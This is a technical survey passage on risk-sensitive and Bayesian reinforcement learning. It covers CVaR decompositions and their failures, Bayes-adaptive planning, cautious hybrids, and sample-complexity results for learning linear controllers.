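In 2015, Yinlam Chow and co-authors showed that a policy's static CVaR also equals its worst expected return over a set of changed transition probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes these changes as multiplicative perturbations with a budget. At each step, an opponent multiplies the probability of each possible transition by a factor. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any trajectory can't exceed 1/α.

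In the two-step example at the 10 percent level, the budget is 10. If the opponent uses all of it on the first step, that loss becomes certain, the second loss keeps its probability of 0.1, and the expected total is 1.1. Using it all on the second step gives the same total. In the nested version, the opponent gets a fresh factor of 10 at each step and makes both losses certain.

This result means that static CVaR, a risk measure, also gives a robustness guarantee. A policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is a lower bound on its expected return in every model that makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely as the nominal model does. When trajectories are long, small errors at each step can put the true model outside this set. If the true probability of each transition along a 50-step trajectory is 5 percent higher than its nominal value, the whole trajectory is 11.5 times as likely, which exceeds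 the limit of ten. Like a KL ball, the set contains no model that allows transitions the nominal model rules out.

### The failure of the dynamic program over risk levels

Chow and co-authors also proposed a dynamic program. It adds a risk level y to the state, which starts at α and records how much of the budget is left. When the opponent multiplies the probability of a transition by ξ, the risk level becomes yξ, and at y = 1 the budget is used up. For a fixed action a in each state,

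V(s, y) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) [r + γV(s′, yξ(s′))],

where each factor ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and their average under P is 1. To find the best policy, Chow and co-authors put a maximum over actions in front of the minimum. The method was attractive because y always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover it with a grid, and because one run appeared to give the optimal policy for every α. According to Hau and colleagues, other researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles, and Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes extended it to their Bayesian planner without a proof.

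Hau and colleagues then refuted the claim of optimality with a one-step process. It starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, and a risky action gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

With the safe action, the worst half of the cases are those that start in state 1, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of the payoff of −50, which has probability 0.2, and the payoff of 10 for the remaining probability of 0.3. The CVaR is then (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4.

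To see where the 4 comes from, let ζ be the probability that the opponent gives to state 1. Against the safe action, the expected return is 10 − 10ζ, and the opponent's best choice is ζ = 1. But the dynamic program lets the agent pick its action after ζ is known. At ζ = 1 the budget is used up, so the agent values the risky action at its mean of 40 and switches to it. The opponent does best with ζ = 0.6, where both actions lead to a value of 4. No such opponent exists when the policy runs, so the agent has nothing to react to. Mathematically, the program replaces

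max over π of min over ζ with min over ζ of max over π,

and the second expression can be larger. The error does not shrink with a finer grid.

The inflated value matters mainly because the resulting policy can also be suboptimal. In another example from Hau and colleagues, also with α = 0.5, the best policy has a CVaR of 50, but the dynamic program computes a value of 100 and returns a policy whose true CVaR is 0. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

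Godbout and Durand use this example to explain the gap. The returned policy earns 0 from one of two equally likely states and 200 from the other. In the dynamic program, the opponent leaves both probabilities at one half, which gives a computed value of 100. Doubling the probability of the bad state would raise the risk level there from 0.5 to 1, where the policy takes a different action with a higher value. In a real run, the risk level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes the action that earns 0 in the bad state, and the return is 0 in the worst half of runs.

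They prove that the program's value for a policy is correct if and only if every history can be assigned a risk level so that two conditions hold. The levels must reproduce a reweighting of trajectories that attains the true CVaR, and the policy must take the same actions at those levels as it takes in the real run. In the example, the reweighting requires a level of 1 in the bad state, but the policy takes the action in question only at levels up to 0.5. A policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level always meets the second condition, so the decomposition evaluates such policies correctly. When the program is wrong, it always overstates the true CVaR, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

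The same process also has no deterministic policy, based on the state and the risk level, that is optimal for all values of α. The optimal policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the bad state with a risk level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no algorithm can compute such a policy. Whether an exact method of this kind exists for a single, fixed α remains open.

### Methods that remain sound

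Nested measures are unaffected, because the nested value is defined by a one-step recursion. Yu and Shen use a measure that is related to nested CVaR but less pessimistic. It takes a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of each step's reward, then averages over the states from which that step can start. They prove that the measure is time-consistent and recast the problem of optimizing it as an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent also chooses the target z for the next reward. Their deep Q-learning version reduced the variance of results, but they tested it only on two very small problems.

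Exponential utility also keeps its recursion, which helps with a related measure, the entropic value at risk (EVaR). It is the worst expected return over all distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most −log α, or 2.3 at α = 0.1. Hau and colleagues show that a published decomposition of EVaR by risk level fails even for a fixed policy. But EVaR can also be written as

max over β > 0 of { J(β) + (log α)/β },

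where J(β) is the exponential criterion for the whole return. Two maxima can trade places safely, so one can solve the exponential problem for many values of β and keep the best result. Hau and colleagues prove that a decomposition by risk level does work for value at risk, which also involves a maximum over risk levels where CVaR has a minimum.

The same idea works for static CVaR. The variational formula maximizes over a target z, so one can fix z, find the policy that minimizes the expected shortfall E[max(z − R, 0)], and then search over z. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that this inner problem can be solved by a policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining target, which changes from z to (z − r)/γ after a reward r.

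In the fee example at the 20 percent level, the best target is a total loss of 0.5. After an initial loss of 1, the agent has already exceeded the target, and any further loss adds in full to the shortfall, so it gambles. After no initial loss, it can pay the fee and still meet the target, whereas gambling would create an expected shortfall of 0.05.

Muni and colleagues point out two practical problems with this method. First, the agent receives no signal until the end, when it learns its shortfall. Second, the Bellman operator contains no reward term, so a learning algorithm that starts from a value of zero everywhere stays there. To converge to the right answer, the algorithm must start from a guess in a restricted class of unbounded functions, which is difficult to enforce with a neural network.

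Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for closing the gap to the target. If b is the remaining target, a reward r earns

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0).

With a target of 10, no discounting and rewards of 4, 3 and 5, the agent receives modified rewards of 4, 3 and 3, because the last reward overshoots the target by 2. The modified rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final shortfall, so they leave the optimal policy unchanged. The new operator is a γ-contraction on all bounded value functions, and clipping remaining targets to the ends of a known interval does not affect the result.

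The agent can then learn values for a grid of targets. Each observed transition updates the values for every target at once, since the next target can be calculated from the current target and the reward. One run yields a policy for every α, because each α corresponds to a different starting target. This is compatible with Godbout and Durand's impossibility result, which concerns policies that track the risk level.

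The grid introduces an error of at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α) in the CVaR, where Δ is the grid spacing. With rewards between −1 and 0, about 5,000 grid points and α = 0.05, this bound is 0.72 for γ = 0.9, where returns span a range of 10, and 79 for γ = 0.99, where they span a range of 100. The guarantee is therefore weak for long horizons and small α.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid with craters, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater. As α fell, the robot increasingly took a longer route and entered fewer craters. Q-learning closely matched the solution computed from the known model, except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. All of these experiments used tables of values. Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, including critics that could take the remaining target as a continuous input.

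## Bayesian reinforcement learning

In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the best action depends on what the agent has learned about the world, so the planner adds the agent's belief to the state. Planning for static CVaR similarly adds a remaining target to the state, because the best action can depend on past rewards.

### Belief as part of the state

Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis is the standard reference for this planning problem, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, trace the idea back to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba. Suppose there is one candidate model P_θ for each value of an unknown parameter θ, and the agent gives θ the probability b(θ). After taking action a in state s and observing s′, the agent multiplies each b(θ) by P_θ(s′ | s, a) and rescales the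 results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the new belief b′. The Bellman equation then covers pairs of a state and a belief:

V(s, b) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_s′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) }.

A policy that attains this maximum everywhere is Bayes-optimal. If the true model is a random draw from the prior (the initial belief), no other policy has a higher expected return. The agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because V(s′, b′) already includes the benefit of being better informed later.

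### The value of information

Suppose a risky action returns 1 under model A and −5 under model B, while a safe action returns 0 under both. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to A, the risky action has an expected return of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so a Bayesian agent takes it. An agent that maximises its worst-case return takes the safe action, because the risky one could return −5.

Suppose the agent can also use a probe that reveals the model but lowers its return by 0.1. It can then take the risky action under A and the safe one under B. This plan's expected return is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice that of acting at once. The worst-case agent doesn't probe either, because under B it would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues make the same criticism of robust Markov decision processes in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2019). Information that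 only changes the probabilities of the models in an uncertainty set leaves the worst case unchanged, so a robust planner assigns it no value.

The Bayesian decision depends heavily on the prior. At a belief of 0.8, the risky action is worth −0.2, and an agent that cannot probe would choose the safe action. If the agent can probe, probing is the best choice for any belief between 0.1 and 0.98.

A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected return averaged over models, which gives only a weak bound for any single model. A policy's shortfall in a model is how far its expected return falls below that of an optimal agent that knows the model. Shortfalls are never negative, so if the average shortfall under the prior is d, the shortfall in a model with prior probability w is at most d/w. For the agent that acts at once with a belief of 0.9, d is 0.5 and w for model B is 0.1, so the bound is 5, which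 is exactly the agent's shortfall under B. Such losses average out across a large fleet of machines that the prior describes, but not for the owner of a single machine.

### Approximate planning

Exact planning is feasible only for very small problems, because there are too many possible beliefs. With five states and two actions, there are up to ten billion histories after ten steps, and each can lead to a different belief. Rounding beliefs to a grid helps only a little. For ten candidate models, a grid with steps of 0.1 has 92,378 beliefs, and one with steps of 0.01 has about four trillion. The planner needs a value for each belief in every state.

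The best-known exception is the multi-armed bandit, which has one state and several actions with unknown rewards. If the actions are independent and rewards are discounted, it is Bayes-optimal to choose the action with the highest Gittins index, a number computed for each action from the belief about that action alone. For other problems, Arumugam and Singh propose measuring difficulty by the information horizon, the worst-case number of steps until the agent has identified the true model. After that, the belief stops changing and an ordinary Markov decision process remains. They also merge similar beliefs, which makes the planning problem smaller but loses some accuracy.

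Mean-model planning avoids the search over beliefs by averaging the candidate models into one and solving that model as if the belief would never change. This can prevent the agent from learning. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between the risky and the safe action, has no probe, and believes A with probability 0.8. Trying the risky action once reveals the model. Over two rounds without discounting, trying it first has an expected return of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, so a Bayes-optimal agent tries it. In the mean model, the risky action has an expected reward of −0.2 in every round, so a mean-model agent always takes the safe action and never finds out whether A is true. Practical versions often add a bonus for actions with uncertain results.

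Posterior sampling, which Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000, draws one model from the belief and follows that model's optimal policy for a whole episode. It then updates the belief and draws again. At a belief of 0.8, this agent tries the risky action in the first round with probability 0.8, so it usually learns quickly. But it never probes, because it treats the sampled model as certain, and probing would then only lower its reward by 0.1. In the one-round problem with a belief of 0.9, posterior sampling earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.8 for probing first.

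A third approach learns a compact substitute for the belief. A neural network, typically recurrent, maps the transitions so far to a short vector, which the policy receives along with the state. Luisa Zintgraf and co-authors trained such an encoder in 2019 on many tasks drawn from one distribution, which serves as the prior. The agent can then learn to probe, because training rewards it for using information within a task. However, the vector only approximates the true belief, and nothing guarantees that it remains accurate on tasks unlike those in training.

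### EUBRL and confidently wrong priors

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, improve on mean-model planning by changing the reward. Let r̂ be the expected reward of an action under the current belief, e a measure of epistemic uncertainty about its reward and next state, and u the ratio of e to its maximum. The agent solves the mean model with the reward

(1 − u) r̂ + u e.

An ordinary bonus adds e to r̂, which gives r̂ full weight even when it is estimated from almost no data. Here the weight on r̂ grows with experience. If the uncertainty falls as 1/√n from its maximum at the first visit, u is 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after a hundred.

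For finite Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and bounded rewards, Ma and Lee prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall from the optimal value over T steps is at most of the order of

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than such factors, and the first term dominates once T exceeds S³A/(1 − γ). With 100 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99, that takes 500 million steps. Ma and Lee also bound the number of steps at which the policy is more than ε worse than optimal.

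These guarantees hold in each model, whereas Bayes-optimality holds only on average over the prior. They limit the total loss during learning but not the loss from any single mistake. They also require a suitable prior, such as a Dirichlet prior for transitions combined with a normal prior for mean rewards with a known noise level. With a normal-gamma prior, which treats the noise level as unknown, the proof can fail in nearly deterministic environments because the measured uncertainty drops to zero too early. Ma and Lee still use this prior in their experiments because they find that it adapts more smoothly.

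They tested EUBRL on small problems with tables of values. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 steps, from 500 runs per method.

| Method | Chain (5 states, noisy) | Loop (9 states, deterministic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean model with a count-based bonus (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

EUBRL scores much higher than the plain mean model, particularly on Loop, but only slightly higher than its best rivals. A variance-based bonus scored 3,465 on Chain, a difference within the standard error, and RMAX, a non-Bayesian method, scored 394 on Loop. EUBRL's advantage was clearer on harder problems. In DeepSea, a grid where only one distant corner offers a worthwhile reward, posterior sampling scaled poorly with grid size. In a noisy version, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every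 run. Ma and Lee leave neural networks to future work.

EUBRL can fail forever if the prior is confidently wrong. The proof uses a two-action bandit in which the agent starts out nearly certain of a false belief. With high probability, the agent keeps choosing the worse action and doesn't collect the data that would correct that belief.

A Bayes-optimal agent can fall into the same trap. Suppose the choice between the risky and the safe action repeats forever with γ = 0.9, and using the probe reduces reward by 0.1. Knowing that A is true would add 10 to the agent's discounted return, so at a belief of p in A, probing changes its expected return by 10p − 0.1. If p is below 0.01, the agent never probes and always plays safe, even if A is true. A prior can therefore prevent learning even when it gives the truth nonzero probability, if that probability is too low to justify the probe.

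### Generalisation as hidden information

The Bayesian view also applies to agents that have finished training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) considers an agent that trains on a limited set of situations and then faces new ones. In one example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can read a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the robot to rely on maps because it can learn to read every training map perfectly. If it misreads more than 5 percent of new maps, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

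The map shows the otters' location, so nothing in the task is hidden. But several ways of reading the maps are consistent with the robot's training, and it doesn't know which is correct. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the full state. Each test episode starts with a model drawn at random from the agent's belief after training. The model stays fixed for the episode, and the agent is never told which model it is. They call this an epistemic POMDP and prove that a policy's return in it equals its expected return at test time if the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

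The best policy in a POMDP generally uses memory. Suppose an agent must keep guessing the label of an image until it is right, and each wrong guess costs 1. After training, it gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. These policies lead to very different numbers of wrong guesses:

- Trying the likelier label first and switching after a mistake costs 0.2 wrong guesses on average.
- Without memory, the best policy picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief, here 2/3 and 1/3. It costs 0.8 wrong guesses.
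- Always choosing the likelier label means that the agent never finishes on a fifth of the images.

Ghosh and colleagues observed the last pattern when they trained DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, on a version of this task with pictures of clothing. DQN treats the problem as fully observed, so it learned one fixed guess per image and repeated that guess after being told it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained to be optimal in any single candidate model can do arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. Adding randomness without regard to the agent's uncertainty, as the bonus in soft actor-critic does, can fail just as badly. The Bayes-optimal action may even be suboptimal in every candidate model, as the probe is here, because an agent that knew the model would never give up reward for it.

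Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The four resamples crudely approximate the agent's belief, much as ensembles of critics do in other methods. LEEP was tested on four games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, after training on 200 levels per game. It scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard policy gradient method, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues had chosen games with large gaps between training and test scores, which are the most favourable cases for such a method. The combined policy also has no memory, so it can hedge between candidate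 models but can't learn from its mistakes within an episode.

### Adding caution

A Bayes-optimal policy can still perform very badly in an unlikely model, and its expected return is only as reliable as the prior. Several hybrids address these problems by giving more weight to models in which the policy does poorly, to unlucky outcomes within a model, or to both. None of them protects against a model that the prior excludes, because they can reweight only what it allows.

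The simplest hybrids take the policy's expected return in each model and apply a cautious criterion to the resulting distribution. Percentile criteria, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010, maximise the level that the policy's expected return reaches with a chosen probability under the belief. A related criterion applies CVaR to models instead of outcomes. The table applies these criteria to the one-round problem with a belief of 0.9 in A.

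| Criterion | Risky action | Probe first | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Return achieved with probability 0.9 | **1** | 0.9 | 0 |
| Return achieved with probability 0.95 | −5 | −0.1 | **0** |
| CVaR over models, α = 0.2 | −2 | **0.4** | 0 |
| Worst prior within a KL divergence of 0.1 | −0.54 | **0.64** | 0 |
| Worst case | −5 | −0.1 | **0** |

Raising the required probability from 0.9 to 0.95 switches the percentile criterion from the boldest choice to the most cautious one, because model B has no effect on the result at 0.9 and alone determines it at 0.95. The CVaR and KL criteria depend on both models and select the probe.

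Sharma and colleagues use CVaR and similar measures over models to guard against a wrong prior. A policy's CVaR at level α is a lower bound on its expected return under every prior that makes no model more than 1/α times as likely as the original prior does. Their planner alternates between improving the policy and choosing the worst prior for it, and it averages the successive policies and priors. One version provably converges to the optimal policy. A faster version has no such proof but gave similar results in their tests.

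The faster version was tested on a simulated patient with 15 possible patterns of response to three treatments. The ordinary Bayesian plan did best when the prior was correct, but its results could worsen rapidly as the true distribution of patients moved away from the prior. Planning with α = 0.2 made the results less sensitive to such shifts but lowered the return under the original prior. Planning with α = 0.6 added some robustness and lowered that return only slightly. The method requires a finite list of models because the opponent adjusts the probability of each one separately.

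Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, allow a continuous range of models. Their opponent can replace the prior with any distribution within a KL divergence of δ, but only once, at the start. This is less pessimistic than an opponent who gets a fresh budget at every step, and the resulting bound covers the expected return under every prior in that ball. For a fixed policy, they prove that the bound equals

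max over β > 0 of { J(β) − δ/β },

where J(β) is the exponential criterion applied to the expected returns of the models. This is the earlier formula for EVaR with δ in place of −log α. Under some regularity conditions, a computer can estimate the bound by simulation with an error that shrinks like 1/√n in the number n of sampled models. Finding the best policy is harder. A single budget for the whole problem rules out ordinary dynamic programming, and the remaining search is highly nonconvex, so Blanchet and colleagues alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it.

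These criteria still average over random outcomes within each model. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in the Bayes-adaptive process, which accounts for both uncertainty about the model and random outcomes within it. They prove that a policy's CVaR equals its expected return against an opponent who can change both the prior and the transition probabilities, subject to a single limit on the combined change. At α = 0.1, for example, an opponent who makes a bad model five times as likely can at most double the probability of any trajectory within that model.

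One of their tests is a betting game with six rounds and a starting sum of 10. The chance of winning each round is unknown, with a prior mean of 0.91. An ordinary Bayesian planner finished with 59.4 on average, but averaged 17.1 in the worst fifth of runs and nothing in the worst 3 percent. With α = 0.2, the cautious planner raised the average in the worst fifth to 20.1 but lowered the overall average to 46.8. With α = 0.03, it finished with almost exactly its starting sum.

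Applying CVaR to the mean model worked badly at α = 0.03, where the agent ended with nothing in the worst 3 percent of runs. The mean model treats each round as an independent draw with a 91 percent chance of winning, so the probability of six straight losses is about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, which gives some weight to games that are almost always lost, it is 1.9 percent. Averaging the models ignores that one bad model would affect every round.

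Rigter and colleagues drew the true model from the prior in every test, so their results don't show how well the planner performs when the prior is wrong. The test scores come from simulated returns, but the planner's search relies on the decomposition by risk level that Hau and colleagues refuted, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply an inner risk measure to the randomness under given transition probabilities and an outer one to the uncertainty about those probabilities. They give the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the incomes of the poorest 5 percent but doesn't know the income distribution. The inner measure is the average income of the poorest 5 percent under a given distribution, and the outer measure averages this number over the worse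 half of the possible distributions. A single CVaR over both sources of uncertainty would not separate low incomes within a distribution from uncertainty about which distribution is correct.

In the sequential version, the agent applies both measures at every step. As with nested CVaR, this permits dynamic programming but gives the opponent a new budget each time. Han and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's computed value and its risk-adjusted value in the true model by a constant times the error in the belief. They measure this error as the outer risk of the total absolute difference between the believed and true transition probabilities. With costs between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the constant is 100 if the inner measure is the mean and 2,000 if it is CVaR at the 10 percent level. Values then range from −10 to 10, so the bound is informative only when the belief is very accurate.

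The agent also keeps its belief fixed while it plans, as in mean-model planning, and updates it only between stages. The plan therefore assigns no value to gaining information, and Han and colleagues make the agent explore by taking random actions a small fraction of the time. In the one-round problem, such a planner would treat the probe only as a penalty of 0.1.

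## Learning a linear controller from data

Exact Bayesian planning is rarely feasible, but linear systems are easier because the unknown model is a few matrices and, when the learner sees the full state, the best controller is also a matrix. The learner can adjust that matrix by trial and error, or estimate the model and compute the controller from the estimate. Both approaches have guarantees, but partial observations make some problems very hard to learn, and training against an adversary can destabilise the system.

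### Policy gradient on the LQR problem

Policy gradient adjusts the entries of K in u = −Kx by gradient descent on the cost. This looks risky because the set of stabilising controllers isn't convex. Suppose a system has two state variables and a separate input acts directly on each, so that a suitable K can give the closed loop any matrix. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 4 in the upper right corner brings every state to zero in two steps, and so does one with the 4 in the lower left. Their average has a 2 in each of those corners and doubles some states at every step.

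In 2018, Maryam Fazel and co-authors nevertheless proved that policy gradient finds the global optimum of the LQR problem. The iterates stay stable because the LQR cost grows without bound as the controller approaches instability. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) calls this property coercivity. In the scalar system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the average cost is 1.618 at the optimum, 5.3 at K = 0.1 and 50 at K = 0.01. Every controller whose cost is no higher than the current one's is therefore at least some fixed distance from instability, and a small constant step size keeps the loop stable throughout.

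A second property, gradient dominance, rules out suboptimal local minima. The gap between the current cost and the optimal cost is at most a constant times the squared norm of the gradient, so the gradient can be zero only at the optimum.

These results require a stabilising initial controller but no model, because the learner can estimate the gradient from the costs of slightly perturbed controllers. But the method converges to the ordinary LQR, whose margins in discrete time can be very small.

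### Implicit regularisation

A learner can get a robust controller by minimising the exponential (LEQG) criterion, or a related upper bound on the average cost, while keeping the worst-case gain below a limit γ. The cost in this mixed H2/H-infinity problem is not coercive, meaning that it can stay finite as the gain approaches γ.

In the scalar system with γ = 2, the worst-case gain stays below the limit for K between 0.577 and 1.214, the robust set. The exponential criterion is 2.32 at the optimum, K = 0.758, 3.44 at the lower edge of the robust set, and 4.90 at K = 1.2. A step from K = 1.2 to just above 0.577 therefore lowers the criterion, with no indication that a slightly longer step would have left the set.

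Zhang and colleagues prove that two update rules stay inside anyway. Let xᵀPx be the worst-case cost from state x under the current controller, and let M = P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P, as in the H-infinity game where disturbances act directly on every state. Define

E = (R + BᵀMB)K − BᵀMA.

The natural policy gradient changes K to K − 2ηE, where η is the step size. The Gauss–Newton update changes it to K − 2η(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹E. The ordinary gradient multiplies E by another matrix, which weights some directions of the state more than others.

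With η = ½, the Gauss–Newton update gives the best input for every state, assuming the old worst-case cost applies from the next step on. In the scalar system the result is K = M/(1 + M). Starting from K = 1.2, three updates give 0.906, 0.775 and 0.759, close to the optimum of 0.758.

The updates stay inside the robust set because the old controller's certificate also works for the new one. The new gain K′ satisfies

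Q + K′ᵀRK′ + (A − BK′)ᵀM(A − BK′) ≤ P.

In the first scalar step, the left-hand side is 1.91 and P is 2.82. By the bounded real lemma, the worst-case gain is below γ if some positive definite P satisfies this inequality strictly and γ²I − P is also positive definite. If the inequality isn't strict, a small change to P makes it strict. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour implicit regularisation, because the iterates satisfy the constraint even though the algorithm never projects them back onto the robust set, which would be hard to do computationally.

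The theorem has several premises:

- The initial controller must already keep the worst-case gain below γ.
- The learner must know the model, or at least have exact values for the updates.
- η may be at most ½ for Gauss–Newton and at most 1/(2‖R + BᵀMB‖) for the natural gradient.

Both methods then converge to the global optimum. The squared size of E, averaged over n iterations, shrinks like 1/n, and convergence is faster near the optimum if disturbances can reach every state. No such proof exists for the ordinary policy gradient.

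A learner that has only sampled trajectories can't realistically compute exact updates. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that the logarithm in the exponential criterion biases gradient estimates, and that the learner can't directly sample the matrix needed to turn an ordinary gradient into a natural one. They therefore solve the equivalent game between controller and disturbance, whose cost is an ordinary expectation.

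Sampling error could also push the controller out of the robust set. In the known-model proof, the controller's distance from the edge of that set can become arbitrarily small as learning proceeds, so even a tiny estimation error could be too large. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single margin holds for all iterations and that a finite number of samples is enough to reach any desired accuracy. Their result covers problems with a fixed finite horizon and bounded noise. Because the method samples the game, training requires a simulator or test rig in which the learner can inject the disturbances.

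### Estimating the model first

The simplest alternative is certainty equivalence, which fits a model to data and then computes the optimal controller as if the model were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that the excess cost is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the error in the estimates of A and B, provided ε is below a threshold. Both the constant and the threshold depend on the system.

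The square arises because the cost is flat at its minimum. A model error of size ε changes the controller by an amount proportional to ε, and the cost rises in proportion to the square of that change.

The table shows how two scalar systems behave when the learner overestimates the strength of the input. One is the system used above. In the other, x(t+1) = 10x(t) + u(t) + w(t), deviations grow tenfold per step without control.

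| Error in input strength | Excess cost, x + u | Excess cost, 10x + u |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.01% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 0.04% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.14% | over 30,000% |
| 20% | 0.54% | unstable |

In the first system, the excess roughly quadruples each time the error doubles. In the second, it stops following this pattern before the error reaches 10 percent, at which point the loop is nearly unstable.

The thresholds in the theorems are far stricter than necessary. For the first system, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only if the model error is below about 0.0009, although the controller works well with an error of 0.2. The theorem shows how the excess cost scales with the error, but it's little help in checking whether a particular estimate is good enough.

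Sarah Dean and co-authors had earlier proposed a robust controller, which explicitly allows for model error. Its guarantee holds for larger errors than the guarantee for certainty equivalence, but its bound on the excess cost is proportional to the error ε. Since ε typically falls like 1/√N with N samples, this bound also falls like 1/√N, while the bound for certainty equivalence falls like 1/N. Robust design is therefore most useful when data is scarce, and Mania and colleagues point out that the experiments by Dean and co-authors showed the same pattern.

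The data must also distinguish between possible systems. If the learner always applies u = −0.618x, the systems x + u and 1.618x + 2u produce identical trajectories, because each reduces x to 0.382x at every step. Adding random probing to the input makes it possible to tell them apart. If the variance of the probing shrinks like 1/√t over time, the total excess cost of learning and control over T steps grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding analysis for the robust controller gives growth like T^(2/3).

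Mania and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to LQG control. Their result is consistent with Doyle's counterexample because the tolerable error depends on the system, and no positive threshold works for every system.

### A lower bound for learning LQG controllers

Lee and colleagues show how expensive the fragile cases are. Their learner receives N recorded trajectories from a system with an unknown parameter θ and must return a linear controller. For any learning algorithm, they consider the average excess cost at the worst parameter value within a small distance of θ, and prove that, once N is large enough, it is at least

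trace(H F⁻¹) / (4N).

H, the curvature of the cost, measures how fast the cost rises as the parameter used to design the controller moves away from the true one. F, the Fisher information, measures how precisely the parameter can be estimated from one trajectory. The bound is large when the data contains little information about the parameters to which the cost is most sensitive.

For the two scalar systems, suppose the learner sees the full state, only the input strength is unknown, and the data comes from the optimal controller. The curvature H is 0.47 for x + u and about 20,000 for 10x + u. But the optimal controller for the second system uses much larger inputs, so each step provides 99 units of information instead of 0.45. After n steps, the bounds are about 0.26/n and 50/n. The second system therefore needs roughly 190 times as much data for the same excess cost, although its curvature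 is about 40,000 times as large.

Lee and colleagues also study partially observed systems. Their version of Doyle's example has two unstable states, a sensor that measures one of them, and an unknown input strength. The sensor noise and the penalty on control both equal σ. As σ falls, H grows like 2048/σ^(3/2), while the information from a fixed exploration policy and the optimal cost both approach constants, so making σ a hundred times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger. Less sensor noise and a smaller control penalty together make the problem harder to learn because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and leaves the loop close to instability. When the learner sees the full state, H grows only like 9/√σ.

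Their second example is a non-minimum-phase system, which first responds to an input by moving the wrong way. A number ξ describes how close the system is to becoming unobservable. As ξ approaches zero, H grows at least as fast as 1/ξ⁷, while the information grows no faster than 1/ξ³, so halving ξ multiplies the bound by 16. The optimal cost also grows, but the ratio of the bound to that cost still doubles.

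In a third example, increasing a sensor setting s makes the cost more sensitive and the data less informative. H grows like 86s and the information falls like 18.6/s², so the bound grows like s³, even though the optimal cost stays near 28. Strong probing raises the information by a factor of about 950, but the information still falls like 1/s².

The bound applies to every algorithm because nearby systems produce almost the same data, so a learner that does well on one must do worse on another. The proof makes this precise with the van Trees inequality, which limits how accurately any procedure can estimate a quantity from random data. It then uses the fact that, in suitable coordinates, the excess cost is quadratic in the controller's deviation from the optimum.

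This includes history stacking, a common reinforcement learning technique that gives the policy several recent observations instead of one. Stacking can help the policy infer hidden states, but like a larger network or a different optimiser, it adds no information about θ to the dataset. Lowering the bound requires collecting more informative data or changing the system or its objective.

The result is limited to offline data and linear controllers that don't adapt during use, and it excludes controllers that leave the loop arbitrarily close to instability. The bound doesn't apply when there is too little data, and a fixed robust controller may then outperform one designed from a poor estimate. With plenty of data, certainty equivalence achieves an excess cost of trace(HF⁻¹)/(2N), only twice the lower bound.

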